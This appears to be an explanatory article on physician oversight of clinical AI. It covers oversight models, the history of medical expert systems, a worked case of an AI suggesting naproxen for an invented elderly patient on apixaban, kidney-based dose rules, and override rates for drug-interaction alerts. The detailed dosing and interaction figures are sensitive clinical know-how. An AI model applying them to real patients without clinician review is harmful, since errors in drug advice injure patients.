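# Physicians in the Loop of Clinical AI: What Their Oversight Should Cover and How to Build It In

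## What it means to have a physician in the loop

Clinical AI is software that does part of the work of medical care, such as taking a patient's history, proposing a diagnosis, or recommending a medicine and a dose. A physician is "in the loop" when the AI's proposals take effect only after a physician approves them. Official documents often use the broader term "clinician in the loop", which covers anyone licensed to give care, including nurses and pharmacists. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) traces the idea to engineering and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society of specialists in health information, supports human oversight of AI, but its *Proposed Policy Positions* describe the human in the loop as "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

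A hospital or practice keeps a patient's history, test results, medicines and orders in an electronic health record. In a modern hospital, a prescription is an entry in that record, and other programs can read the entry before the pharmacy does.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* quotes an older definition by Wyatt and Spiegelhalter, which requires the program to use at least two items of patient data and to produce advice specific to the case. Software that warns a doctor who has just ordered amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy meets this definition, since it uses both the order and the allergy. An online drug handbook doesn't meet it because it uses no patient data.

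A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, and write an answer by repeating that prediction. Developers adapt them to medicine by training them further on medical text or by having them retrieve documents before answering. This method produces fluent answers to almost any question but doesn't guarantee that they are true. The reviewer's job therefore differs from checking an allergy alert, which fires whenever the conditions in its rule hold. Anyone can read that rule to see why the alert fired, but there is usually no such rule behind a language model's answer.

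### From consultation programs to language models

In 1972, researchers in medicine and computer science at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria likely to be causing a severe infection and recommended antibiotics. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules, and physicians consulted it much as they would a specialist, answering its questions and then receiving a recommendation. A first evaluation went well but was hard to interpret because it was unblinded and the infectious disease specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each test case. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in a medical journal in 1979, therefore compared the program with clinicians in a blinded evaluation. MYCIN's developers concede in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that hospitals never used it routinely, even though it could explain its reasoning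 and had a help command and a spelling corrector.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, by Miller, Pople and Myers, describes a University of Pittsburgh program meant to cover all of internal medicine. Its scope was so broad partly because Myers, a prominent clinician, wanted to encode some of his own diagnostic expertise. By 1990 Miller had turned against the design. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had been too ambitious and that this helped to explain why so few doctors used such programs. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician gives the program the findings and receives a verdict. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, their redesigned system, QMR, gave the user far more control.

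Hospitals adopted more modest tools. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* traces the progression from if-then rules that flag drug interactions and allergies, to machine learning models that predict conditions such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), to AI agents, which coordinate several models and tools and can carry out tasks with or without a human in the loop. As with the oracle, a physician can again describe a case and receive an answer, but now the answer comes in fluent prose and an agent may be able to act on it.

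American physicians have adopted these tools quickly, though mainly for reading and paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 percent of respondents said they had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. Only 17 percent used it to assist diagnosis. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share of physicians using AI at 81 percent, a figure that has circulated widely. That number includes the 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and the survey report labels it "any awareness or use".

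### In, on and out of the loop

AMIA's one-page diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* sorts clinical AI by how much a human does before the output takes effect.

A human in the loop reviews and approves the AI's output before any action is taken. The family physician Tod Stillson runs an online urgent care company that works this way. In *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design*, Stillson (2026) describes software that takes the patient's history and sorts thirty-nine acute conditions into four pathways, one of them for emergencies. A licensed physician then reviews every case that qualifies for treatment and authorizes each diagnosis and prescription.

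With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while a person supervises and steps in if needed. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a study of European rules for medical software, describes a system that reads prostate MRI scans. The system rules out disease on some scans and sends uncertain ones for manual review. Handing over a case because it meets a set condition is called escalation. Users can also override the software and send a scan to a radiologist, such as when the image is poor.

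When the physician is out of the loop, the AI decides and acts with no human review. Roughly the same thing happens when someone describes a symptom to a public chatbot and follows its answer, except that the patient is the one who acts. A state program in Utah aims to let AI renew prescriptions for certain medicines without a clinician approving each renewal.

The arrangements differ in what happens if the physician does nothing. In Stillson's service, the patient gets no prescription, while in the prostate example, a scan that the software has cleared stays cleared. An overworked physician in the loop therefore causes delay, provided they actually review each case, whereas an overworked physician on the loop lets errors through unnoticed.

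The test is useful because official labels can mislead. The AMA maintains the codes with which American doctors bill for their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, divides AI software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data that a physician must interpret. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation, and the appendix gives it three levels:

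- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it.
- At Level II it gives the physician a reasonable opportunity, for example through an alert, to cancel an action before the action begins.
- At Level III it starts managing the patient and continues unless a physician intervenes.

Level I is "autonomous" for billing purposes but has a physician in the loop by AMIA's definition. Most of the debate needs a narrower definition, in which an AI system is autonomous if its decision takes effect without a clinician's approval of that case. This definition covers Levels II and III, and every system with a physician on or out of the loop. The billing categories still matter in practice. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in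 2021, on subjects that include insulin dosing.

### Approving a case and shaping a system

Companies also speak of physician involvement when doctors helped build a product, which is easily confused with doctors reviewing its outputs during care. AMIA distinguishes the clinical loop, in which a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output during care, from the design loop, in which clinicians and patients help create and refine the tool. It adds a governance loop, for deciding what a hospital deploys and on what evidence, and a learning loop, for monitoring the tool afterwards. Radiologists take part in both the design and clinical loops. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes them labeling images and validating outputs while developers are still training a model, and editing the model's findings before these enter a patient's record.

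OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Stillson reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries contributed to it, with over 600,000 reviews of the model's output. Their work may well have improved the answers, but it doesn't put a doctor between the chatbot and a particular person asking about chest pain. Stillson objects that physicians who advise a company do not answer for any patient's outcome, and he points to OpenAI's terms of service, which state that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. He sells a rival arrangement and so has an interest in the argument, but advising a company is still different from being responsible for a patient.

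A physician who approves individual cases may have had no say in which patients the system accepts, what it asks them, or what appears on the review screen. The World Medical Association's webinar summary *Best Practices in Medical AI Development* (2025) describes a chief executive with no health care background who assumed that a consultation for a urinary tract infection could take under a minute. A doctor reviewing cases from a product built on that assumption could refuse a prescription, but would not have the answers to questions the software never asked. A doctor involved in the design could have included those questions for every patient. But no design team can foresee everything about the next patient, which is why approving cases individually still appeals.

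### Signatures, liability and disclaimers

Oversight means that a qualified person examines what the AI proposes and is able to change it. Several things resemble this from a distance.

A physician can sign off on a queue of renewals without opening a single record, and the paperwork will look the same as if he or she had read them all. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that human judgment protects patients only if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and has a practical way to intervene. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reviewer must be independent, meaning able to form a view that does not simply come from the AI. This is hard when the physician sees only the AI's own summary of the patient, because the review will miss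 any fact the summary leaves out.

Some critics think most physician review is little more than a signature. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) relays a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who call the human in the loop symbolic reassurance because time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it) so often reduce review to cursory approval. How often this happens has to be measured in experiments, because it does not follow from the definition of oversight.

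Legal responsibility is a separate issue. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient, and risking liability for a delayed diagnosis if the software is right. The doctor is responsible either way, but that doesn't help them work out which judgment is correct. It may make them more careful, or it may equally lead them to order the biopsy. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* observes that much of the work of making medical AI safe falls to individual clinicians, and that a growing body of research finds them poorly prepared for it. Toro-Tobon worries that the arrangement moves responsibility from developers to doctors without giving doctors the means to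 meet it.

A disclaimer advising patients to see a doctor is the form of physician involvement furthest from oversight. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four language models in July 2025 and graded the 908 answers. In 97 percent of the answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Three of the four models mostly gave an outright referral even for low-urgency questions, for which human raters had judged online advice a sufficient first step. With such a referral, no clinician learns that the patient asked, and a patient who ignores the advice has only the chatbot's answer.

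Other researchers have found that such warnings are disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) documented a fall between 2022 and 2025, and Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, reports that answers about imaging now rarely carry one. These findings are probably compatible with those of Reis and colleagues, who used one scale for both statements of the model's limits and advice to see a doctor, because a model can drop the statement while keeping the advice. No physician looks at the case, whether such warnings are becoming more or less common.

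### What to check, when, and by what mechanism

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, ask institutions to specify who reviews an AI's output, when, with what information and authority, and how they record the review. A prescribing example shows why these details matter. Metoprolol and verapamil both slow the heart, and together they can slow it dangerously. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* proposes that when an AI flags this pair, the alert should go to a clinician for confirmation and the software should never change the medicines by itself. The principle is clear, but anyone building such a system would still have three questions to answer.

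The first question is what the clinician should check. A clinician can confirm in seconds that two drugs interact, but deciding what to do about it may require knowing the patient's heart rate, other illnesses, kidney and liver function and full list of medicines, and having some idea of how good the evidence is that the patient needs either drug.

Oversight also differs in when it happens. In embedded consultation, a clinician advises while the decision, or the system itself, can still change. This might be while a prescription is still a draft, or while developers are writing the rule that triggers a drug-interaction alert. In post-hoc review, the clinician looks at decisions after they have taken effect, perhaps by auditing a sample of last month's prescriptions. That may improve next month's prescribing, but it comes too late for a patient who has already taken both drugs.

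The last choice is the mechanism for review. The software can have an approval gate, which blocks an order until a named clinician authorizes it. It can instead let most orders through and escalate those that meet a set condition, such as a dangerous pair of drugs or a missing kidney test. Or a hospital can adopt a policy that clinicians must review all AI output without changing the software, but then the order reaches the pharmacy whether or not anyone has read it.

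## The patient data and checks that a prescribing decision requires

A reviewer has to check a prescription against the particular patient. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, wrote 40 complex hospital cases containing hidden prescribing errors. A reviewer would need more than the name of the medicine to spot the most common errors, which were unsuitable doses, drugs that the patient's condition ruled out or that had caused a reaction, and interactions between drugs.

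In this invented case, a 76-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart), type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. She takes apixaban to prevent clots, lisinopril for her heart and blood pressure, furosemide to clear excess fluid, and metformin for her diabetes. Her last blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was 1.4 mg/dL. Her knee hurts from osteoarthritis, and an AI system suggests naproxen.

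A clinician who checked only whether naproxen treats arthritis would approve the suggestion. Naproxen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen. A drug's label is the full prescribing information that the FDA approves. In an April 2021 version of naproxen's label, the *Highlights of Prescribing Information* lists osteoarthritis among the drug's uses, usually at 250 or 500 mg twice a day.

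### What the prescriber has to know

Without the indication (the reason for giving a medicine), nobody can weigh the drug's benefit against its risks, and often nobody can check the dose. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, lists the usual dose as 5 mg twice a day in atrial fibrillation, 10 mg twice a day in the first week after a clot in the leg or lung, and 2.5 mg twice a day after a hip replacement. An order for 2.5 mg twice a day could therefore be right after a hip replacement but half the usual dose for atrial fibrillation. The diagnosis is usually in the health record, though not always attached to the order. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) found that language models often miss a drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis. For a painful knee, the record may not be enough. In someone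 who takes an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), a newly swollen knee could mean bleeding into the joint, which naproxen would make worse, so somebody has to examine the knee.

Her comorbidities are in the record's problem list and in specialists' letters, but a diagnosis alone often omits details the prescriber needs. Under the FDA label for naproxen, prescribers should avoid the drug in severe heart failure unless they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk, and an entry for "heart failure" may not state how severe it is. Under the apixaban label, the drug is not recommended for people with artificial heart valves, and an entry for atrial fibrillation doesn't show whether she has one. The clinician also has to ask her about past stomach ulcers, because one from thirty years ago would raise her risk of a serious bleed on naproxen and may not be in any electronic record.

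The health record lists the medicines clinicians ordered and pharmacy data list the ones she collected, but someone usually has to ask her to find out what she actually takes. Ibuprofen, aspirin and low-dose naproxen need no prescription in the United States, so she may already be treating her knee with the drug the AI has just suggested. Aspirin matters because she takes apixaban. In the main trial of apixaban for atrial fibrillation, according to the FDA label, the bleeding rate was 3.4 percent a year among patients who also took aspirin and 1.8 percent among those who did not. Aspirin users probably had more heart disease to begin with, so aspirin may not explain the whole difference. St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, lowers the amount of apixaban in the blood and leaves the patient less protected against a stroke.

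Overlooking a drug allergy can be fatal. The naproxen label rules out the drug for anyone who has had asthma, hives or a similar reaction after aspirin or another NSAID. An empty allergy field in a health record can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

The patient's past response to a drug includes both benefit and harm. If naproxen upset her stomach in 2019, or did nothing for the knee, there is little reason to try it again. Facts like these are often in free-text notes, which a program that reads only coded entries will miss. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* describes a language model, used by Barman and colleagues, that found 30 percent more cases of harm in the notes of patients on cancer immunotherapy than diagnosis codes did. If she had a reaction at home and never mentioned it, the information has to come from her.

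Laboratory results are easier to find, but they may be out of date. A creatinine result from last winter is a poor guide to her current kidney function if she has since had a bad stomach infection. In a safety notice on metformin, the FDA calls for a kidney test at least once a year, and more often for patients at higher risk, such as the elderly. A prescriber considering naproxen would also want recent potassium and hemoglobin results, because lisinopril and naproxen can each raise potassium, and slow bleeding lowers hemoglobin.

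Liver function is harder to assess from a record than kidney function. The dose of apixaban doesn't change in mild liver disease. The label has no dosing recommendation for moderate disease, and the drug isn't recommended in severe disease. These grades depend on both blood tests and signs such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen, so a program with only laboratory data can't assign them.

Age is reliable in almost any record. Recorded weight is less reliable, particularly in heart failure, where a patient can gain or lose several kilograms of fluid within weeks. Software can rule out pregnancy in a 76-year-old from her date of birth, but for a woman of 30 the record may be weeks out of date, so the clinician has to ask her or order a test. The naproxen label, for example, limits the drug's use from about 20 weeks of pregnancy and advises against it from about 30, because it can harm the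 fetus's kidneys and heart circulation.

A patient also has to be able to take the medicine. She may have trouble swallowing tablets, paying for them or remembering a second dose. Gaps between refills in the pharmacy data can be a sign of such trouble, but they don't show its cause. The remedy depends on the cause and on the drug. If she has trouble swallowing tablets, for example, she could crush apixaban and mix it into applesauce, but she must not crush delayed-release naproxen, because its coating has to stay whole.

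A patient's aims are rarely in any record. She may want to walk to the shops again or only to sleep through the night, and she may fear a stroke far more than she minds a sore knee. In *CPGs may not be best for older patients*, the geriatrician Cynthia Boyd advises clinicians to learn what matters most to a patient's quality of life and which risks and burdens the patient will tolerate. A prescriber who doesn't learn this can choose a drug that treats the condition but leaves her worse off by her own standards.

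### One blood test, three dose rules

The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so its level rises as they fail. A small, elderly woman has less muscle and makes less creatinine, which means that a level only slightly above normal can hide a large loss of function. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, published in 1976, allows for this. It estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

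creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine (mg/dL)), multiplied by 0.85 for women

For this patient that is (64 × 60) ÷ (72 × 1.4) × 0.85, or about 32 mL/min. A 40-year-old man who weighed 80 kg and had the same creatinine would have a clearance of about 79 mL/min.

The naproxen label advises against the drug when creatinine clearance is below 30. She passes by two points.

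Metformin has a different rule. A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), a current label, uses the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a related measure that laboratories usually calculate themselves from creatinine, age and sex. CKD-EPI 2021, the equation that most American laboratories now use, gives her an eGFR of about 39. Patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take metformin. The label advises against starting it between 30 and 45, and if a patient already taking it falls below 45, the prescriber should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. An AI that proposed starting her on metformin today would therefore go against the label, but renewing an existing prescription is permissible if somebody has weighed those benefits and risks.

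Apixaban's dosing rule uses the creatinine level itself. In atrial fibrillation, the dose falls from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets at least two of three conditions: age of 80 or more, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. She meets only the weight condition, so 5 mg is correct. The trial behind the FDA approval used this same rule, so a woman like her would have received 5 mg in it. If a prescriber chose 2.5 mg out of caution about her age and kidneys, the lower dose might protect her less against stroke.

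Small changes in her creatinine would alter these answers one at a time. In the table below, her age and weight stay the same.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Creatinine clearance (mL/min) | eGFR | Naproxen, by the kidney rule alone | Apixaban, twice a day | Metformin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (now) | 32 | 39 | Allowed | 5 mg | Weigh benefits and risks |
| 1.5 | 30.2 | 36 | Allowed | 2.5 mg | Weigh benefits and risks |
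| 1.6 | 28 | 33 | Not recommended | 2.5 mg | Weigh benefits and risks |
| 1.8 | 25 | 29 | Not recommended | 2.5 mg | Stop |

Creatinine can vary by 0.1 mg/dL between tests without any real change in the kidneys. Weight matters just as much here. If swollen ankles raise her weight from 60 kg to 62 kg, she meets none of the three conditions for a lower apixaban dose, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL would no longer be enough to qualify her.

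Software can do the arithmetic easily, but it has to use the right number in each rule. At a creatinine of 1.6, a program that applied the metformin rule to her clearance of 28 would prompt the clinician to stop a drug that the label still allows.

### How naproxen acts on her other medicines and illnesses

A drug-drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect or danger of another. A drug-disease interaction occurs when a medicine causes harm because of another illness the patient has. According to *The Development of Practice Recommendations for Drug-Disease Interactions*, the response to a drug-disease interaction may be to avoid the drug, adjust it, or monitor the patient more closely. Naproxen has both kinds of interaction in this patient.

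The interaction with **apixaban** is the most immediate danger. Apixaban slows the chemical steps that form a clot, while naproxen makes platelets less sticky and damages the stomach lining, so she would be more likely to bleed and the bleeding would be harder to stop. The FDA apixaban label lists long-term NSAID use as a risk factor for bleeding. It also reports that a laboratory measure of apixaban's effect rose by 50 to 60 percent when people also took naproxen. According to the FDA naproxen label, older patients are at greater risk of serious stomach bleeding, which can occur without warning symptoms.

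**Lisinopril and furosemide.** The kidney filters blood under pressure. When the pressure is low, the body makes prostaglandins, which widen the vessel leading into the filter. Naproxen blocks them. Lisinopril relaxes the vessel leading out, which lowers the pressure further, and furosemide reduces blood volume. Most people tolerate each drug alone, but together the three can stop the kidney from filtering. The naproxen label includes a warning that kidney function can worsen when an NSAID is added to a drug like lisinopril in patients who are elderly, are short of fluid or have weak kidneys. She meets at least two of these conditions, and too much furosemide would also leave her short of fluid. Naproxen also makes furosemide less effective at removing salt and can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure.

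**Metformin.** Naproxen can affect metformin indirectly. The kidneys remove metformin from the body, so if naproxen injures them, metformin builds up and can cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous accumulation of acid in the blood. A-S Medication Solutions lists kidney impairment, age of 65 or more and acute heart failure among the risk factors for lactic acidosis. She already has the first two, and naproxen could bring on the third.

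**Heart failure and high blood pressure.** NSAIDs make the body retain salt and water, which furosemide is meant to prevent. In a pooled analysis of randomized trials cited on naproxen labels, patients on NSAIDs were hospitalized for heart failure about twice as often as patients on placebo. NSAIDs can also raise her blood pressure.

**Atrial fibrillation and diabetes.** NSAIDs increase the risk of heart attack and stroke. The relative increase seems similar for everyone, but people who start with a higher risk suffer more additional events. Diabetes and high blood pressure put her in the higher-risk group, and she takes apixaban because she is at risk of a stroke.

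None of these warnings is an absolute ban. The naproxen label has three contraindications (situations in which nobody should use the drug): allergy to naproxen, an allergic-type reaction to aspirin or another NSAID, and coronary bypass surgery. As far as her record shows, none applies. Her kidney function is also just above the cut-off, and her record doesn't describe her heart failure as severe. Software that blocked only contraindicated orders would therefore let this one through, but blocking every order with a warning would stop a large share of ordinary prescriptions. Some warnings also deserve less weight than others. *The Development of Practice Recommendations for Drug-Disease Interactions* notes that the evidence behind such warnings in official product information is sometimes insufficient.

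The clinician therefore has to consider the warnings together. In this case, the combined risk is clearly too high. Naproxen could make her bleed, injure her kidneys and worsen her heart failure, and the kidney injury could make two of her other medicines unsafe at their present doses. She would probably take naproxen for months, since arthritis is a long-term condition. A physician who saw all of this should refuse the order.

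### Safer options for the knee

Several obvious fixes don't work. Adding omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, would protect her stomach but not her kidneys or heart. Celecoxib, an NSAID that is gentler on the stomach, would also leave her kidneys and heart at risk, and the pooled analysis found a similar doubling of heart failure admissions with drugs of its type. Stopping apixaban so that she could take naproxen would be even worse. The FDA apixaban label opens with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots.

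It makes more sense to begin with exercise and physiotherapy, perhaps with a walking stick or a knee brace. None of these interacts with her medicines. If she also needs a drug, an NSAID gel such as diclofenac, rubbed into the one painful knee, puts only a small fraction of the usual amount into the blood. It still requires some care with her kidneys and her apixaban, including a repeat creatinine test after a few weeks. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) avoids most of the problems above, but it gives only modest relief in osteoarthritis and can damage the liver at high doses. A steroid injection into the joint may help for some weeks, but she would need to know in advance that it can raise her blood sugar for several days.

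Other substitutes have the same problems. Doctors sometimes prescribe duloxetine, an antidepressant, for chronic knee pain, but the apixaban label lists its drug class among those that raise the risk of bleeding. Prescribers should also avoid duloxetine in severe kidney disease, and she is close to that stage. Opioids can cause confusion and falls, and a fall is more dangerous for someone on an anticoagulant. If nothing else works, she might consider a knee replacement, but she would have to stop apixaban at least 48 hours before surgery.

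Which of these to try first depends on what she wants. If her main problem is that the pain wakes her at night, acetaminophen at bedtime may be enough. If she wants to walk further, exercise is probably the better choice.

### When every guideline is right and the sum is wrong

A patient can reach this point without anyone making a mistake, because most clinical practice guidelines, the recommendations that professional bodies draw up from research, deal with one disease at a time. A diabetes guideline leads to metformin, an atrial fibrillation guideline to an anticoagulant, a heart failure guideline to lisinopril, and an arthritis guideline to an NSAID. An AI system that answered a question about a knee by looking up an arthritis guideline would also overlook the patient's other diseases and drugs.

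Multimorbidity means having two or more long-term conditions at once. *Advancing multimorbidity management in primary care* describes three ways the guidelines for these conditions can conflict: one disease can affect another, a treatment can worsen a disease, or two treatments can clash. "Treatment" here includes diet and exercise as well as drugs.

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) worked out what would happen if a doctor followed all the relevant guidelines at once. Their hypothetical patient was a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate severity. They tried to keep her treatment simple and cheap, choosing generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and the least potential for harm. She would still take 12 medicines,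 in 19 doses at five times of the day, at a cost of $406 a month. The guidelines also recommended 14 non-drug activities.

One of the 12 medicines was naproxen, 250 mg twice a day, alongside lisinopril, a diuretic, metformin and low-dose aspirin. The AI's suggestion for the woman with the sore knee is thus much the same as the plan careful doctors made by combining the guidelines of 2005. Boyd and colleagues noted that the naproxen in their own plan could raise blood pressure, weaken the diuretic and, with aspirin, cause bleeding. The exercise advice also conflicted, because the osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise and the diabetes guideline cautioned against it for some patients with advanced nerve damage. Of the nine guidelines for common chronic diseases that the team reviewed, only four addressed older patients with several illnesses, and none discussed the total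 burden of treatment on patients or their caregivers.

A single invented patient can't show how common such conflicts are. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) argued that studies of hand-picked patients probably overstate the problem, so they counted interactions across whole guidelines. A general practitioner and two pharmacists listed every long-term drug treatment that 12 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), Britain's guideline body, recommended starting. For three of the guidelines, they then looked up each drug's interactions in the *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference on medicines.

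| Guideline | Potentially serious drug-drug interactions | Of these, mentioned in the guideline | Potentially serious drug-disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Mentioned in the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | 2 | 32 | 27 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 111 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Depression | 89 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

These are counts of possible combinations, not of injured patients. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be if it happened, not how likely it is. The true number of combinations is higher because Dumbreck and colleagues left out drugs for short-term illnesses, including short courses of NSAIDs.

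Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions call for different remedies. Nearly all the conflicts between a drug and a disease involved the kidneys, and about 23 percent of patients with heart failure and 14 percent of those with type 2 diabetes have chronic kidney disease. A guideline could reasonably cover these conflicts in a paragraph. There are far too many conflicts between drugs to print, so Dumbreck and colleagues called for interactive guidelines. Software can search the combinations well, but the clinician then has to decide which of them matter for the patient.

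More recent reviews suggest that progress has been slow. Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, reviewed 2,509 recommendations in 18 Canadian guidelines and found that 72 percent dealt with a single disease. Two-thirds did not mention any health outcome, which leaves doctors little basis for choosing between conflicting recommendations. The guidelines dated from 2012 to 2018, so newer ones may do better. *A need to integrate pharmacological management for multimorbidity into dementia guidelines* examined seven Australian guidelines and found that none gave specific direction on managing medicines in patients with several conditions.

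Guideline writers can fairly say that they expect doctors to use judgment and that there are thousands of possible combinations of diseases. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a ten-year report from an international group of guideline developers, describes the difficulty of covering these combinations while keeping the advice usable, and notes that several guidelines now deal with multimorbidity directly. The evidence is often missing too. Trials tend to leave out elderly people with several illnesses, according to *Multiple diseases and polypharmacy in the elderly*, although this varies by drug. In the two main trials of apixaban for atrial fibrillation, for example, nearly a third of the patients were 75 or older. A recommendation that follows a guideline can therefore still be wrong for the patient, and a reviewer who checks an AI's advice only against the guideline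 for that one disease will miss the error.

### Which checks follow from a rule

In the table below, "rule" means software can settle the check from recorded data, if the data are correct and recent. "Judgment" means a clinician has to weigh something, and "conversation" means someone has to ask the patient.

| Check | Where to find the data | How to settle it | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | Record, examination | Judgment | Naproxen treats osteoarthritis, if that is what hurts |
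| Comorbidities | Record, specialists' letters | Rule to find conflicts, judgment to weigh them | Heart failure, high blood pressure and weak kidneys count against naproxen |
| Prescribed medicines | Record, pharmacy data | Rule to find conflicts, judgment to weigh them | Naproxen conflicts with apixaban, lisinopril and furosemide, and indirectly with metformin |
| Medicines bought without prescription | The patient | Conversation | Ask about aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen and St John's wort |
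| Allergies | Record, the patient | Rule if recorded, conversation if blank | Ask about reactions to aspirin and other NSAIDs |
| Kidney function | Laboratory results, age, weight | Rule | Clearance 32 mL/min, eGFR 39 |
| Apixaban dose | Age, weight, creatinine, indication | Rule | 5 mg twice a day, or 2.5 mg if creatinine reaches 1.5 |
| Continuing metformin | eGFR | Rule to raise the question, judgment to answer it | Below 45, so weigh benefits and risks |
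| Liver function | Laboratory results, examination | Judgment | Check before settling on regular acetaminophen |
| Weight | Record, scales | Rule, judgment if fluid is changing | Exactly at the apixaban limit |
| Pregnancy | Date of birth, the patient, a test | Rule at 76, conversation in younger women | Not relevant |
| Recent results | Laboratory results | Rule for their age, judgment after any illness | Repeat creatinine if the last test is old |
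| Past response | Notes, the patient | Conversation | Ask what she has tried for the knee |
| Ability to take the medicine | Pharmacy refills, the patient | Conversation | Ask about swallowing, cost and missed doses |
| The patient's aims | The patient | Conversation | Walking further, sleeping better or avoiding a stroke |
| Final choice of treatment | All of the above | Judgment and conversation | Refuse naproxen and offer exercise, a gel or acetaminophen |

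## How well alert software and language models perform these checks

Hospitals already use software for many rule-based checks. The most familiar example is the drug interaction alert. The software uses a knowledge base in which each entry lists two drugs, a grade for how serious their interaction is, and what to do about it. When a prescriber selects a medicine, the program looks up its interaction with each of the patient's other medicines. If it finds an interaction graded as serious enough, a message interrupts the prescriber. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message describes the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug.

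A lookup gives the same result every time. It would flag naproxen for the woman with the sore knee as soon as anyone ordered it, if apixaban was on her list. It also produces many messages. A patient on 12 medicines has 66 pairs to check (12 × 11 ÷ 2). A basic program gives a pair the same grade whether the patient is a healthy 40-year-old or has failing kidneys.

### Why prescribers dismiss most alerts

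Prescribers override most drug interaction alerts, dismissing the message and going ahead with the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an overall override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90 percent.

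Overriding an alert isn't always a mistake, and physicians who do so may still be following its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92 percent. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27 percent). These responses were counted as overrides even though the physicians said they were following the alert's advice. The stated reasons don't show whether physicians went on to monitor their patients.

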